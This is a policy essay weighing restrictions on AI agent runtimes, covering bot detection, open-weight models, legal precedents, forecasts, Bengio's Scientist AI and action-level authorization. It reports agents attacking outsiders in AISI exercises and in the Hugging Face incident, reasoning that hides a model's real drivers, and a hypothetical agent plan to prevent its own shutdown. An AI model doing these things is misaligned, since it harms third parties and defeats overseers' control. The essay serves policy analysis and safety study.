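Websites often block agents that their owners want to admit. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that a site may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk. *The next hurdle for AI agents* (ClawBeat, 2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that human-verification checks have stopped agents even at Walmart, which has an agreement with Meta. An audit in August found that Target sometimes blocked shopping agents by accident. In one case, Muse failed to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours, and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon.

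Better identification could reduce these mistakes. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, which lets agents prove their identity with a cryptographic signature that other programs can't easily copy. Websites can then choose which agents to admit. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site also publish a file stating what agents may do there. The paper predicts that many agents will follow such rules if they can, so that sites could concentrate on detecting the rest.

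Signatures that identify agents would help regulators as well as shops. A website could learn from OpenAI's signature who was responsible for an agent, but not whether the user had approved its latest action. OpenAI would have to vouch for that, and a regulator could audit its records. A home-made runtime could visit without a signature, so websites would have to decide whether to treat all unsigned visitors, including ordinary people, as suspicious.

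### The arithmetic of false alarms

Detection is especially difficult if forbidden agents are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day and 0.1% of them are forbidden. A detector that catches 90% of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 109,000 sessions a day, of which only 9,000 would be forbidden.

- Of the 10,000 forbidden sessions, it catches 9,000 and misses 1,000.
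- Of the 9,990,000 permitted sessions, it flags 99,900.
- Of the 108,900 flags, 9,000 are right, which is about 8%.

More than nine flags in ten would therefore be false, although the detector is wrong about only 1% of permitted sessions. Spending five minutes checking each flag would take 9,075 hours a day, or more than 1,100 full-time reviewers. If the provider closed every flagged account without checking, it would penalize about eleven permitted sessions for each prohibited one. Anthropic's mistaken bans in January were a small example of this problem.

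The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the forbidden sessions are.

| Share of sessions forbidden | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 5% | 450,000 | 95,000 | 83% |

Enforcing a narrow rule against a few dangerous uses would produce mostly false alarms. Most flags would be correct under a broad rule against running agents unattended, but only because so many people would be breaking it, and the authorities could not pursue 450,000 cases a day.

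A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. In the first example, an independent check with the same error rates would keep 8,100 of the correct flags and 999 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. But two checks of the same data are rarely independent. If one check flags a permitted coding agent because it sends requests all night, the other probably will too. People who want to break the rule will also learn what triggers the detector, so a catch rate of 90% would be hard to maintain.

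### Open-weight models on private machines

When a user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can count or refuse the requests. If the user also writes a short runtime for it, no supplier can withdraw either part of the agent.

In 2023, anyone who wanted that freedom had to use a much weaker model. In mid-2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* put the lag behind proprietary models at three to six months, and it was still a matter of months late in the year. If the seven-month doubling time cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds, the best proprietary agents can handle tasks about 2^(3/7) ≈ 1.3 times as complex with a three-month lag, and 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 times as complex with a six-month lag. A rule enforced only through proprietary providers would therefore delay the use of a new capability by a few months.

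Hardware requirements provide some control over who can use the largest open-weight models. At four bits per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 200 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. People can run smaller open-weight models at home, but these are usually less capable. Someone who wants to use one of the largest has to buy expensive equipment, rent a machine from a cloud host, or use a company that runs open-weight models for customers.

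A company that hosts openly released models receives its users' prompts and can refuse service, so a law could treat it just like OpenAI. But anyone with enough hardware can start such a company, and a user can choose one in another country.

A cloud host that rents out bare machines has the customer's payment details and can see that the hardware is suited to AI. It can't tell whether the customer is running an agent, doing medical research or running a permitted chatbot without looking inside the machine, where businesses also keep confidential data. Hosts are better at acting on complaints. If a website reports an attack from a particular address, the host can identify the machine and switch it off, whatever model it is running.

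### Published code and free speech

A ban on publishing runtimes would also face an obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction. The case law began with export rules on encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that an encryption program's source code was protected expression, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

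A restriction on code can be lawful even if the code is protected speech. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting the program or linking to it. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when run rather than the ideas it expressed. Such a restriction is lawful if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

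A government could defend a ban on publishing runtimes in the same way. But DeCSS had one main function, which Congress had already outlawed, while the same runtime can run with or without human approval. The tutorial by Lieret and colleagues would be hard to ban because it prints a complete runtime to teach readers how agents work. Lieret and colleagues could also argue that a rule against running agents unattended would serve the same purpose without restricting their article.

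A rule on running the program would be much easier to defend, because it mainly governs conduct. American law therefore gives regulators a reason to target users, who are numerous and hard to observe, rather than the relatively few authors. Even a successful case against an author may achieve little. The order against the magazine did not remove DeCSS from the many other sites that had copied it.

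### The ticket-bot law

The United States has already tried to stop people from using one kind of automated software. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, targets resellers who use bots to buy large numbers of tickets before ordinary fans can. The law avoids having to define a bot by forbidding people to get around the security measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchasing limits. It also forbids people to sell tickets that they knew or should have known were obtained that way.

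The Federal Trade Commission announced its first cases under the law in January 2021, more than four years after it passed. The three New York ticket brokers it charged agreed to penalties totalling $31 million but paid about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The Commission brought no other cases in the law's first eight years. Bots remained a problem, and Ticketmaster partly blamed them when its sale for Taylor Swift's tour broke down in November 2022.

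Enforcement increased in 2025 after an order from President Trump. In August the Commission sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, which it accused of buying nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year through thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. The next month it sued Ticketmaster, alleging among other things that the company had knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits. Ticketmaster earns fees when brokers resell tickets on its site, so it may have had a reason to overlook violations.

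This record is discouraging because ticket bots should have been easier to police than runtimes would be. The bots all had to visit a small number of ticket sellers, and the brokers had to sell what they bought, which left a trail of accounts and payments. An agent that runs on private files may leave no trail. But the four years without a case suggest that enforcement was a low priority as well as difficult, and a regulator with more staff could have acted sooner.

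The law's wording may be more useful than its record. A rule on runtimes could similarly prohibit people from evading a website's block on agents or a provider's approval requirement. It would then apply where a company had already set a limit and had a chance of noticing the evasion.

### Forecasts from 2023

Early discussions of AutoGPT included proposals to restrict providers. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results of a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and experts. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, held it in spring 2023. Participants discussed whether agents like AutoGPT would repeatedly improve their own runtimes. The proposed remedy was to restrict APIs so that a model could not call itself in this way. A second measure, which the workshop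 called export controls, would forbid anyone in the United States to release the weights of a model above a certain level.

| Question | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| US API restrictions by 2027 | 7% |
| Both API restrictions and export controls by 2027 | 5% |
| Self-improvement without API restrictions | 90% |
| Self-improvement with API restrictions | 67% |
| Self-improvement with both measures | 60% |

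At first sight, API restrictions do most of the work, and export controls lower the risk by only another seven points. But the 67% figure covers every future with API restrictions, including those that also have export controls. By the workshop's own numbers, those make up 5/7 of the total. If *x* is the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then

(5/7 × 60%) + (2/7 × *x*) = 67%, so *x* ≈ 85%.

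On this reading, API restrictions alone reduce the risk only from 90% to about 85%, and most of the benefit requires controlling open-weight models too. The calculation is uncertain because an average of five or six people answered each question, and different groups may have answered different questions. Aldred describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further information could easily change them.

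The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. As the participants expected, the United States has not adopted the API restrictions. They gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and developers of open-weight models surpassed it well before then. Agents have rewritten parts of their runtimes, but no known agent has become steadily more capable that way.

### The value of partial enforcement

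Supporters of a restriction can reply that no law stops everyone. Speed limits save lives even though many drivers break them. This is a good answer for accidents and prompt injection, because the typical victim is an honest user who wants the agent to act safely. PocketOS, for example, had no reason to evade a rule that protected its own database. If hosts had to require user approval for high-risk actions by default, most such users would probably leave the setting on, as long as they got few requests.

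A restriction on hosted agents would be practical to enforce. Meta's Muse gained over 10 million users in about six weeks, so a single order to the company could change the settings of millions of agents. A regulator could also test the service without searching users' homes.

Partial enforcement is less effective against deliberate misuse, because people who intend harm are more likely to evade the rule. If a law stops 90% of forbidden sessions, but the other 10% belong to determined criminals who cause half the harm, it prevents at most the other half. It might prevent less if some honest users move from a provider that monitors for attacks to a private machine that nobody monitors.

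For a catastrophe that a single agent could cause, the value of partial enforcement depends on how likely each agent is to cause it. If 10,000 forbidden agents each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Enforcement that leaves 1,000 of them running cuts this to about 10%. But if each agent has a 1-in-100 chance, a disaster is almost certain even with 1,000 agents. The "unilateralist's curse" that the Center for AI Safety raised over ChaosGPT is therefore a strong objection only if the remaining agents are individually quite dangerous, as those run by criminals with good models may be.

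Premise 4 is sound for agents that companies host, and reasonably sound for runtimes that call a provider's model, as long as the rule concerns something the provider can observe. It largely fails for open-weight models on private machines. Users of those models could still have a duty to keep approval steps on, but it would matter mainly after an accident, when a court had to decide whether the user had been careless.

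## What a restriction would cost

Premise 5 is that the benefits of a restriction outweigh its drawbacks. The obvious drawback is that agents would no longer do some work, or would do it more slowly. A restriction might also make people less safe, by delaying agent failures they would learn from or by pushing developers towards designs that are harder to inspect.

### The work that would be lost

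CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) cites a count by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of more than 10 million Muse accounts in the United States and Canada. People had set these up by 21 October, about six weeks after the agent's launch. The number of accounts is weak evidence of the benefit. If Muse saved each account holder an hour a month, it would save 120 million hours a year, but if most people tried it once and left, it would save almost nothing.

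Careful measurements are harder to find than user counts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

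Those tools are badly out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones later in 2025, and programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many participants had also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably understated the time saved. Agents have improved much since then, so the benefit to programmers is probably larger now. But the first trial is a good reason to distrust users' own estimates, which were wrong by about 39 percentage points.

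The loss also depends on the rule. Suppose a coding agent needs 120 commands to fix a failing test. If the user takes 15 seconds to approve each command, approvals would take 30 minutes in total. Reviewing a batch of work instead would take three minutes per batch.

| Rule | Interruptions | User's time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | None, because the agent can't run | The whole task |
| Approval of every command | 120 | 30 minutes |
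| Review after every 50 actions | 2 | 6 minutes |
| Approval of listed high-risk actions only | Usually none | Almost none |

Waiting for a review can take longer than the review itself. An agent that starts a 400-action job at midnight under the 50-action rule may stop within minutes and do nothing until its user wakes up. Limits on consecutive actions therefore cause the most delay in long unattended jobs, which are also the jobs where an error can go unnoticed for longest.

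A complete ban would also take agents away from people who use them for safety work. METR's small team, for example, could not have reviewed the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack in six days without AI agents.

### The agent overhang

In April 2023, Mowshowitz argued that it was good for people to be building agents already, even though he feared what later ones might do. He would have preferred AI that only answered questions, such as how to build safe fusion plants. But people were plainly going to wrap code around any model they could get. If they held off for a few years and then started, the world would suddenly face very capable agents with no experience of weaker ones. He called this danger an agent overhang. His argument has four premises:

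1. People will turn capable models into agents, and nobody can stop them.
2. Models will keep improving, so agents that arrive later will be more capable from the start.
3. Weak agents will fail in ways that people notice and survive.
4. People will respond to these failures by making later agents safer.

Events have mostly confirmed that people will build agents. Companies now do more than wrap code around a model. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that they also train models by trial and error to use software tools and complete tasks in the outside world. It is less certain whether anyone could have stopped this, because no government has tried a general ban.

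The size of an overhang depends on how fast models improve while agents are forbidden. At the seven-month doubling time in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a three-year ban that then collapsed would release agents able to handle tasks about 2^(36/7) ≈ 35 times as complex as before the ban. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the past improvement came from training models to act, which a ban might discourage. But small overhangs do exist. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two runtime settings, without changing the model.

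Under a ban on public use, AI companies would presumably go on testing agents in their laboratories, so their staff would still see failures, but everyone else would depend on what the companies chose to publish.

Early agents failed in survivable ways, as Mowshowitz had hoped. However, AutoGPT failed mostly through incompetence, which can reassure people as easily as warn them. Some people who followed ChaosGPT's run in 2023 said it made them less worried because its planning was so poor. Later incidents were much clearer warnings.

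Mowshowitz wanted people to agree in advance on what should alarm them. Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, had suggested that the ultimate test for an agent was to make money, and Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would commit to worrying if one passed. Criminals' agents now do most of the work in large data thefts, but people still choose the targets, so observers could disagree about whether that counts as passing.

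The evidence is most mixed for the premise that people learn from failures. Anthropic found that users approve dangerous commands and built an automated check that catches far more of them than users do. In AISI's simulated exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may not have taken the exercises as real. AutoGPT's guide recommended a sandbox when agents were still too weak to do much damage, yet in the summer of 2026 test agents from some of the world's best-informed organisations reached strangers' computers.

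Bengio concluded in September 2026 that such behaviour could keep getting more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. If he is right, three years of warnings have led to better barriers around agents but have not removed the cause of the behaviour.

The overhang argument is still a good argument against a complete ban, especially one that only honest users obey. Most of the remaining agents would belong to people who hide what they do, so the warnings would come from crimes. The argument is weak against approval steps, because an agent's request to delete a database gives the same warning as the deletion would, even if the request is refused.

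### Plans in plain language

Some AI safety researchers welcomed the first runtimes because people could read their plans. AutoGPT's plans and BabyAGI's task list were in ordinary English. The researchers feared the alternative, an agent trained as a single system, whose plans existed only as patterns among billions of numbers. A law that discouraged runtimes with visible plans might push developers towards that alternative.

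Readable plans appear to help. Claude Code's users rejected its plans far more often than its single commands, and METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face partly because the agents had written down what they were doing. Written instructions also have some effect. An explicit order not to attack prevented most of the attacks in AISI's replay of the worst Mythos 5 run.

The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. Mythos 5's original reasoning had suggested that it thought the target was part of the exercise. In the same replay, it continued its attack even when told that the target was a real person, so someone who had read only the original reasoning would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

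Asking the model what it would do is no more reliable. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers do not necessarily predict how it will behave in a runtime, because the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ, though it describes the evidence as preliminary. Mythos 5's answers are consistent with this argument, since they usually acknowledged the harm when researchers asked directly.

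Models have some ability to report on themselves. In an experiment listed by LawZero, an AI safety organisation that Bengio founded, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had chosen. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. But answering a multiple-choice question about a disturbance is much easier than explaining one's actions completely and honestly.

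The legibility argument is also weaker now because the technology has changed. In 2023 the runtime prompted the model for one small step at a time, so much of the planning appeared between the steps. Models now do more of their reasoning privately before each reply, and one reply can contain a program that takes hundreds of actions. This happened without any restriction on runtimes. The argument still supports keeping plain-language plans and logs, which are useful evidence of what an agent did, even if they are weak evidence of why it did it.

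### Scientist AI

Bengio claimed in 2023 that society could get most of AI's benefits without agents. If that is true, society would lose much less from a ban. In 2025, he and colleagues developed the idea into a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without acting in it. They expect it to speed up research and to serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

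The central part is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. An ordinary language model also calculates probabilities, but of which word comes next in a text, so it can give a popular falsehood a high probability.

Before training, software would sort the data into facts and communication acts. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. If an article claims that a drug works, the Predictor learns that the article made the claim, and has to estimate from all the evidence whether the drug works. This is meant to let it learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals and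 deceptions.

The second safeguard concerns how developers reward the Predictor. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts the World Cup. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. An AI rewarded for what happens after it answers could learn to do the same. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore require "consequence-invariant" training, in which the score depends on a fixed set of data and never on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still forecast those effects if someone asks.

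The guardrail uses this ability. It compares the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it stays silent:

increase in risk = logit(chance if released) − logit(chance if withheld), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe works and a 30% chance that revealing the 55% figure leads to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, the log-odds of harm would rise by −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, a roughly 42-fold increase in the odds. The system withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold set by its designers. The same method could check an agent's actions. In *AI Safety* (2026), the Predictor forecasts what will happen if an agent takes an action such as installing a software patch.

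Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short if we assume that *C* has a limit. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be calculated directly in practice.

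They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the proof does not assume independence. Independence matters a lot to the figure, though, because real errors tend to share causes. If one blind spot produced all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%.

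The argument also does not cover isolated, unintentional errors. A guardrail could have wrongly approved the deletion of PocketOS's database without any hidden goal or coordinated deception. Scientist AI might well prevent such accidents, but the proof does not guarantee that it would.

### What exists so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting the data must achieve but provides no finished method, and it leaves several of its main assumptions to be tested in future experiments. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not settled on a product. Its immediate plan was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany, and Be Giant's *How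 to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Even a finished Predictor would replace only some of what agents do. It would be most useful where people mainly lack knowledge. In medical research, for example, it could estimate which of several drug targets is most promising and leave the experiments to scientists. It would be much less useful for claiming a refund, because the user already knows how and wants someone else to fill in the form. Programming falls between the two, because the Predictor could estimate whether a proposed fix will work, but something else would have to write the fix, install it and run the tests.

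So Bengio's claim is plausible for science but weak for errands, which are a large part of what Muse and Dots offer. A government that banned agents now would lose their work in both areas and have no Scientist AI to replace it.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

People could also make a Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way that AutoGPT made one out of GPT-4. A short runtime would be enough:

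1. Have an ordinary model suggest ten possible actions.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal.
3. Carry out the most promising action, record the result and start again.

A critic of Bengio and colleagues gave the example of a program that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move, with no change to the program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and counts any question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as an agent, though one that acts through text and has less control over events. It also predicts that economic pressure will push developers towards full autonomy. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it.

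Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its users. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent, and it does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of such agents. Bengio himself wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted to explore building safe agents on this foundation, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Bengio now believes that the honest Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, or that it will arrive in time to matter.

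An agent of this kind could still be safer than today's. Its goal would come from the user and from code that people can read, and the Predictor would have no goal of its own to hide. But honest predictions do not make a plan harmless. If a user wants an online shop's sales to keep growing, the plan most likely to succeed may be one that stops anyone from switching the agent off. An honest Predictor would rate that plan highly, and the runtime would choose it unless the guardrail detected the harm. Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could write a runtime without the guardrail.

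Bengio's position has therefore moved a long way from a ban on systems that act. In the 2026 design, any agency belongs in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", meaning a runtime. This is close to what defenders of readable agents wanted in 2023. A ban that defined runtimes by their loop could prohibit this design as well as AutoGPT.

On present evidence, Premise 5 fails for a complete ban. The benefits of agents are poorly measured but probably large, the proposed substitute is unfinished, and honest users would lose most of the early warnings that agents provide. The premise is much stronger for a rule requiring users to approve each action on a short list of high-risk ones. This would take users little time and show them the most dangerous requests before the agent acts on them.

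## Restricting models or single actions instead

Asking users to approve a few high-risk actions is a small burden, but a government might get more protection by regulating the models that agents call, as PauseAI prefers, or the actions themselves, whoever performs them, instead of the runtime. Premise 6 is that neither alternative gives more protection than a rule on runtimes. The weaker form is only that a rule on runtimes adds some protection the others lack.

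### Few companies to watch

Anyone can write a runtime, but training a leading model takes a great deal of money and specialised hardware. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, the think tank's head of technology policy, names three American companies with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It mentions five others that are developing such models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A regulator could inspect all eight companies, but could not inspect each of the 10 million people with Muse accounts.

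Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, makes an early version of this argument. Andrea Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, and wrote the paper as advice for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It proposes two thresholds for training compute:

- Below the "danger threshold", developers could train models as before.
- Between the two thresholds, a developer would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low.
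- Above the "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model except a single international institution.

Miotti described 10²⁴ operations as around the size of ChatGPT, so the cap was strict even then. By Meta's count, its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times the cap. A fixed cap becomes looser over time, because new techniques produce the same abilities with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model with the same abilities as one that takes 38 times the cap today would fit under it in a little over five years. Miotti expected the international institution to update the thresholds for this reason.

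A cap on training adopted now would not affect existing models, so every model behind the incidents of 2026 could stay in use. Miotti's paper addresses this separately with a "kill switch" that would let a government halt a training run or withdraw a model from the public. Officials would practise using it every few months. In one suggested drill, they would imagine that a new prompting technique had let ChatGPT users carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and would work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

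### The withdrawal of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. Miller (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review, and Stanciuc (2026) reports that access began to return the next day.

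Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the big question had been whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The release of GPT-5.6 showed that it was not. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, and did not launch it broadly until the administration agreed in July.

The June order shows how quickly a government can stop agents by acting through a model provider. A single instruction to Anthropic cut off every agent that relied on its copies of the two models, whatever runtime the agent used and whether or not anyone was approving its actions. No rule on runtimes could work as fast. But the order also cut off people who only wanted to ask the models questions.

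Its legal basis was disputed. Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The legal website Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, to create such a system lawfully, and the order invoked none. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc" form of licensing.

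Conner objects that the president now controls the release of powerful models in near-total secrecy. In theory, the administration could give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Because so few companies are involved, a rule on models is easy to enforce but also easy to abuse. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was still unclear which models it covers.

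The framework has a large gap in any case. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, says that it calls for tests only of closed American models with leading hacking abilities. It exempts American open-weight models, which no government can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

A review before release may also miss how a model behaves in a runtime. The department cleared Mythos 5 on 30 June, and in July the model attacked outsiders during AISI's hacking exercise. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking, so the department may have been right to clear the version that customers use. But nobody learned of this behaviour until AISI gave the model tools and let it run.

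### Regulating uses instead of models

Many critics of model-level regulation think it aims at the wrong thing. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made the case early and at length. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues as follows:

1. A model takes in numbers and returns numbers. It does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm.
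3. The only way to prevent misuse of a model is therefore to keep the model itself away from the public and offer a narrow, controlled service.
4. The few people with full access then gain enormous power over everyone else, and others will try to steal the model or train their own.

Howard concludes that governments should regulate how AI is used, mainly by holding people liable for the harm they do. Howard would also require disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and a safety check before some connections are made. In a later passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard compares a model's developer to the maker of a web browser or a word processor, and argues that if such makers were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools.

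The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the same view in their essay "AI safety is not a model property". According to a summary in *How should AI be regulated?*, they doubt that requiring companies to make their models safe would stop serious criminals, who can get around the safeguards. The summary also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compares AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and he argues that it makes more sense to regulate the bomb than the motor.

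An honest company and a thief could each ask a model to write a polite email telling a customer about the company's new bank details, and both would want exactly the same text. Only the sender and the owner of the account differ, and the model's developer can see neither.

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why restricting models is awkward for lawmakers. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use carries different risks. A rule for the model has to rely on what these uses share, which is little more than technical facts such as its size or training compute. Such rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and Barocas recommend regulating particular uses, along with everything else that could prevent the harm in each case.

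Regulators may also have time to do this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. Their argument is less reassuring about personal agents, which have spread much faster, but tasks such as shopping are not safety-critical.

These arguments support a rule on runtimes more than they first appear to. Howard says harm begins when someone connects a model to a system that can act, and a runtime makes that connection. Requiring someone to approve an agent's payments would restrict how the model is used, but everyone could still download and study it.

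Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for advanced models. It argued that a model's abilities are hard to predict without intensive testing, so untested models could pose severe risks once people use them. It also argued that industry-specific rules would probably miss some of the worst dangers. Howard replied that developing a model harms nobody, because a model can cause harm only when someone uses it.

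The attack on Hugging Face complicates that reply. In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, points out that the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI was testing the model but had also connected it to tools, which counts as use in Howard's sense. His principle still applies, but a law limited to products for the public would not have covered the attack. Howard came close to this point in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it in a product or service. Deployment can be internal to a company, and a law about release would hardly affect companies such as OpenAI that release few of their models.

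The comparison with motors is weaker because models, unlike motors, have a tendency to do things their installers never intended. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models differ greatly in this tendency. Only testing the model can reveal such differences, and a customer choosing an agent would want to know about them.

Liability also has a limit. It gives people a reason to be careful, and it can compensate a company for lost data, but it can't cover a catastrophe larger than the person responsible could ever pay for. PauseAI and Miotti worry most about this kind of harm, for which the case for testing models before release is much stronger.

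### Proof before an irreversible act

If harm depends on use, a rule could apply when an agent does something irreversible. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes this idea from how institutions treat doctors and financial officers. A prescription for a controlled substance requires a patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a separate authority, but nobody monitors how the doctor chooses the drug.

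The same arrangement for an agent has four steps:

1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, which action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random reference number and a list of the proofs it needs.
2. The agent asks an independent source for each proof. The source checks one fact and returns a signed statement that includes the reference number and an expiry time.
3. The agent gives the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, and makes sure nothing is missing.
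4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. If they satisfy the rule, it carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

Each source signs with a secret key that the agent does not have, so the agent can deliver a proof but can't forge one. The reference number stops the agent from reusing an old proof. The hub records every decision in a log that links each entry to the earlier ones, so altering an entry leaves evidence.

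In one of the paper's examples, an agent can deploy new software only after separate services confirm that the software passed its tests, that the tests covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approved it, and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Permissions can also depend on earlier ones. Before an agent prescribes a drug to a patient from another hospital, it may have to show the hub's receipt for the transfer of the patient's records.

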